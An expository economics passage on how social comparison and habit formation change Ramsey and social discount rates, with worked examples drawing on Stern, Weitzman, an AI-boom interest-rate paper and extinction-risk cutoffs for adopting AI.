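The published abstract by Johansson-Stenman and Sterner calls the condition on compensation quasi-concavity, which is backwards. If preferences are quasi-concave in the usual sense, each further dollar that others gain requires at least as much compensation as the last. For example, u = log c − 0.5C is quasi-concave, with h = 0. Individual risk aversion is 1, but the planner's curvature is 2 when everyone consumes 1, so the social rate is above the Ramsey rate. The formula R − γ = σ + h is still correct, and it holds here because σ = −1.

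Turri's function is another exception. In the example above, people prefer others' consumption to be uncertain, so h is negative, and the planner's rate, 4%, is higher than the Ramsey rate of 3%.

### What comparison does to well-known discount rates

Johansson-Stenman and Sterner apply their formula to two sets of values from the debate over climate policy. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government used ρ = 0.1%, a curvature of 1 and growth of 1.3%. The economist Martin Weitzman discussed a case with ρ = 2%, a curvature of 2 and growth of 2%. The table shows the resulting discount rates at a = 0.5, along with new calculations for growth of 10%.

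| Assumptions | Ramsey rate | Social rate, ratio form | Social rate, difference form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weitzman, 2% growth | 6% | 5% | 4% |
| Weitzman, 10% growth | 22% | 17% | 12% |
| Stern, 1.3% growth | 1.4% | 1.4% | 0.75% |
| Stern, 10% growth | 10.1% | 10.1% | 5.1% |

Small differences in the discount rate compound over a century. With Weitzman's values, preventing $1 million of climate damage 100 years from now is worth about $2,500 today at the Ramsey rate, $6,700 in the ratio form and $18,300 in the difference form. With Stern's values, it is worth $247,000 at the Ramsey rate and $472,000 in the difference form. The ratio form also gives $247,000 because R is 1 in Stern's case.

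Comparison affects the social rate more when less of the Ramsey rate comes from time preference. Weitzman told Johansson-Stenman and Sterner that he personally favoured a ρ near zero and a curvature of 2.5 or 3. With ρ = 0, a curvature of 3 and 2% growth, the Ramsey rate is still 6%, but the social rate at a = 0.5 is 4% in the ratio form and 3% in the difference form.

These reductions all assume that the original curvature is R, not a γ estimated from national saving or interest rates. If the curvature expresses an ethical view about how much an extra dollar should count for a rich generation, the planner has to decide whether that view already accounts for comparison.

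### Interest rates and an AI boom

The private rate also helps determine interest rates. People who expect to be much richer want to save less or borrow, which pushes rates up until enough people are willing to save. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) uses this relationship to examine what investors expect from AI. With log utility and ρ = 1%, growth of 1% a year implies a real interest rate of 2%. Growth of 30%, the paper's benchmark for a transformative AI that goes well, implies 31%.

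As an exception, they note that if utility depends entirely on the difference between a person's consumption and the average, shared growth does not lower marginal utility, so even an AI boom would leave the interest rate unchanged. This result depends on whether people compare their consumption with the average by difference or by ratio. At a = 1, the general formula becomes ρ + σg, which is 1% in the difference form but 31% in the ratio form. People who got no benefit from shared growth could therefore have either rate.

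Chow and colleagues also compared the yields on inflation-linked bonds with forecasts of long-term growth, and found that real rates are higher when expected growth is higher. This finding counts against the extreme version of the difference form, but it can't be used to infer the value of a, because any positive γ would produce the same pattern.

Uncertainty about growth makes the form of comparison less important. Suppose yearly growth over the next 20 years is equally likely to be 2% or 10%. An extra dollar in 20 years is worth much more if growth is 2%, so the discount rate depends mostly on that case. With Weitzman's ρ and R, the yearly discount rate is 9.3% without comparisons, 8.0% in the ratio form and 6.5% in the difference form. If 10% growth were certain, the rates would be 22%, 17% and 12%.

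### When habit lags behind growth

With a reference that moves at once, the discount rate jumps when growth accelerates and then stays at its new level. A lagging reference makes it overshoot. Abel's formulas for asset prices imply that, if people compare their consumption with what others consumed last year, the private rate in the ratio form is

ρ + R × (growth over the coming year) − a(R−1) × (growth over the past year).

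With Weitzman's values and a = 0.5, the discount rate is 5% while growth is steady at 2%. If growth rises to 10%, the rate is 21% in the first year, because the reference has risen by only 2%. The reference then rises by 10% a year too, and the rate settles at 17%. When growth returns to 2%, the rate drops to 1% for a year, because the reference is still catching up with the earlier growth and an extra dollar will soon matter more to people.

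A habit that adjusts more slowly spreads these changes over several years. The next table gives new calculations of the private rate for an external habit with adjustment speed θ = 0.2. It uses ρ = 2% and a = 0.5, with R = 2 in the ratio form and γ = 1 in the difference form.

| | No comparisons, γ = 2 | Ratio form | Difference form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady 2% growth | 6% | 5% | 4% |
| Growth has just risen to 10% | 22% | 21% | 18.7% |
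| Five years later | 22% | 18.1% | 13.3% |
| After a long boom | 22% | 17% | 12% |
| Growth has just returned to 2% | 6% | 1% | 0% |
| Five years later | 6% | 3.9% | 2.5% |

The planner's rate can differ from these private rates even though a is constant, because the harm from today's consumption arrives with a lag. In the version with a one-year lag, the planner's rate for the first year of the boom is about 24%, compared with 21% for an individual. With log utility in the ratio form, the two rates are equal throughout, and the lag has no effect on either.

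Campbell and Cochrane designed their habit rule to avoid large swings in interest rates, which they regard as a fault of many habit models. The swings in the table follow an unprecedented fivefold rise in expected growth, so past interest rates are of little help in judging whether the swings are realistic.

Published work on discounting with habit mostly concerns ordinary fluctuations. In *Green asset pricing*, Benmir, Jaccard and Vermandel (2020) calculate the best price for carbon emissions, which equals the discounted damage from one more ton. Their 2024 revision estimates several utility functions on American data for 1973–2023, and the one that fits best includes a slowly changing internal habit. People with such a habit worry more about bad years and so value future consumption more, which makes the carbon price 32% higher than in standard models.

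The carbon price also becomes five times more sensitive to the business cycle. In a recession, people's consumption is close to their habit level, so they badly want to consume now and give future damage less weight. Benmir and colleagues find that habit raises the value of the future on average but lowers it in bad times. Their estimates do not extend to growth of 10%.

### What a discount rate can tell a planner about extinction

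A discount rate is useful for small decisions about money in a world where people survive, such as when to pay for a safety programme. With Weitzman's values and the ratio form, a $1 billion bill due in ten years is equivalent to $607 million today if growth is 2%, but only $183 million if growth is 10%. If waiting did not increase the danger, a society that expected a boom would have good reason to pay later, when it was richer.

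The decision whether to adopt AI is too large to evaluate by discounting consumption. Heal argues that a planner can discount consumption when a project, such as protecting a local forest, leaves the path of the economy roughly as it was. If a decision changes the whole path, the planner has to add up utility instead, because marginal utility depends on the choice.

The shortcut can fail badly. In Jones's example, with γ = 2 and a net discount rate of 2%, the discount rate for consumption is 6% under ordinary growth and 22% under AI growth.

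| Method | Value of AI growth, in years of today's consumption | Implied extinction cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Discount the extra consumption at 6% | Infinite | 100% |
| Discount the extra consumption at 22% | 3.3 | 1.0% |
| Add up utility on each path | 16.7 | 4.9% |

At 6%, the extra consumption grows faster than the planner discounts it, so its total value is infinite. This rate values an extra dollar for people who are thousands of times richer as if they were still on the slow path. Using 22% is the opposite mistake, because it values even the first gains as if people were already on the fast path.

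The social discount rate does not measure the loss from extinction. It compares a dollar for people today with a dollar for people in the future, which only makes sense if both groups exist. It depends only on marginal utility, so the constant ū has no effect on it. At γ = 2, a planner with a v of 6 and one with a v of 12 have the same discount rate, but for 10% growth the first would accept a 4.9% risk of extinction and the second a 2.6% risk.

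A planner can convert future lives into dollars and then discount them, but must let their dollar value rise with consumption. With Weitzman's values and a v of 6 today, a year of life a century from now is worth about 375 years of today's consumption. Discounted at 6%, it is worth 15% as much as a year of life now. If the planner kept the value of a year of life at today's level, the figure would be 0.25%. The correct figure is also about 15% in the ratio form, and 16% with 10% growth. Growth raises the discount rate and the value of life almost equally, so the remaining discount is mostly time preference.

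### Extinction risk as part of time preference

Time preference can include the risk of extinction. If humanity has a 1% chance of ending each year, a dollar promised for next year is 1% less likely to reach anyone. This risk adds about one percentage point to the Ramsey, private and social discount rates, however people compare their consumption with others'. Stern set ρ at 0.1% to allow for this risk, which implies an almost 10% chance that humanity ends within a century.

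Growiec and Prettner distinguish extinction risk from ordinary mortality. A selfish person discounts for both, since either would end their life. A family that cares equally about all its descendants discounts at the death rate plus the extinction risk minus the birth rate. If the birth and death rates are equal, only the extinction risk remains, because children can carry on the family after its older members die, but not after extinction.

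A one-time extinction risk raises the social discount rate only for the year in which people face it. If AI carries a 5% chance of extinction next year and none after that, it adds about five percentage points to next year's rate and nothing to later rates. A planner who has already multiplied the value of the future by 95%, as Jones's formula does, would count the risk twice by also adding those five points.

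Including extinction risk in ρ is enough when the planner cannot change that risk. A policy that reduces the risk lowers ρ, which makes future consumption more valuable, but the benefit of survival still depends on the full utility of being alive, including ū.

Growth and extinction risk both raise the discount rate, so a high interest rate could mean that people expect either one. With log utility and ρ = 1% before any extinction risk, a rate of 11% is consistent with 10% annual growth and no extinction risk, or with 2% annual growth and an 8% chance of extinction each year.
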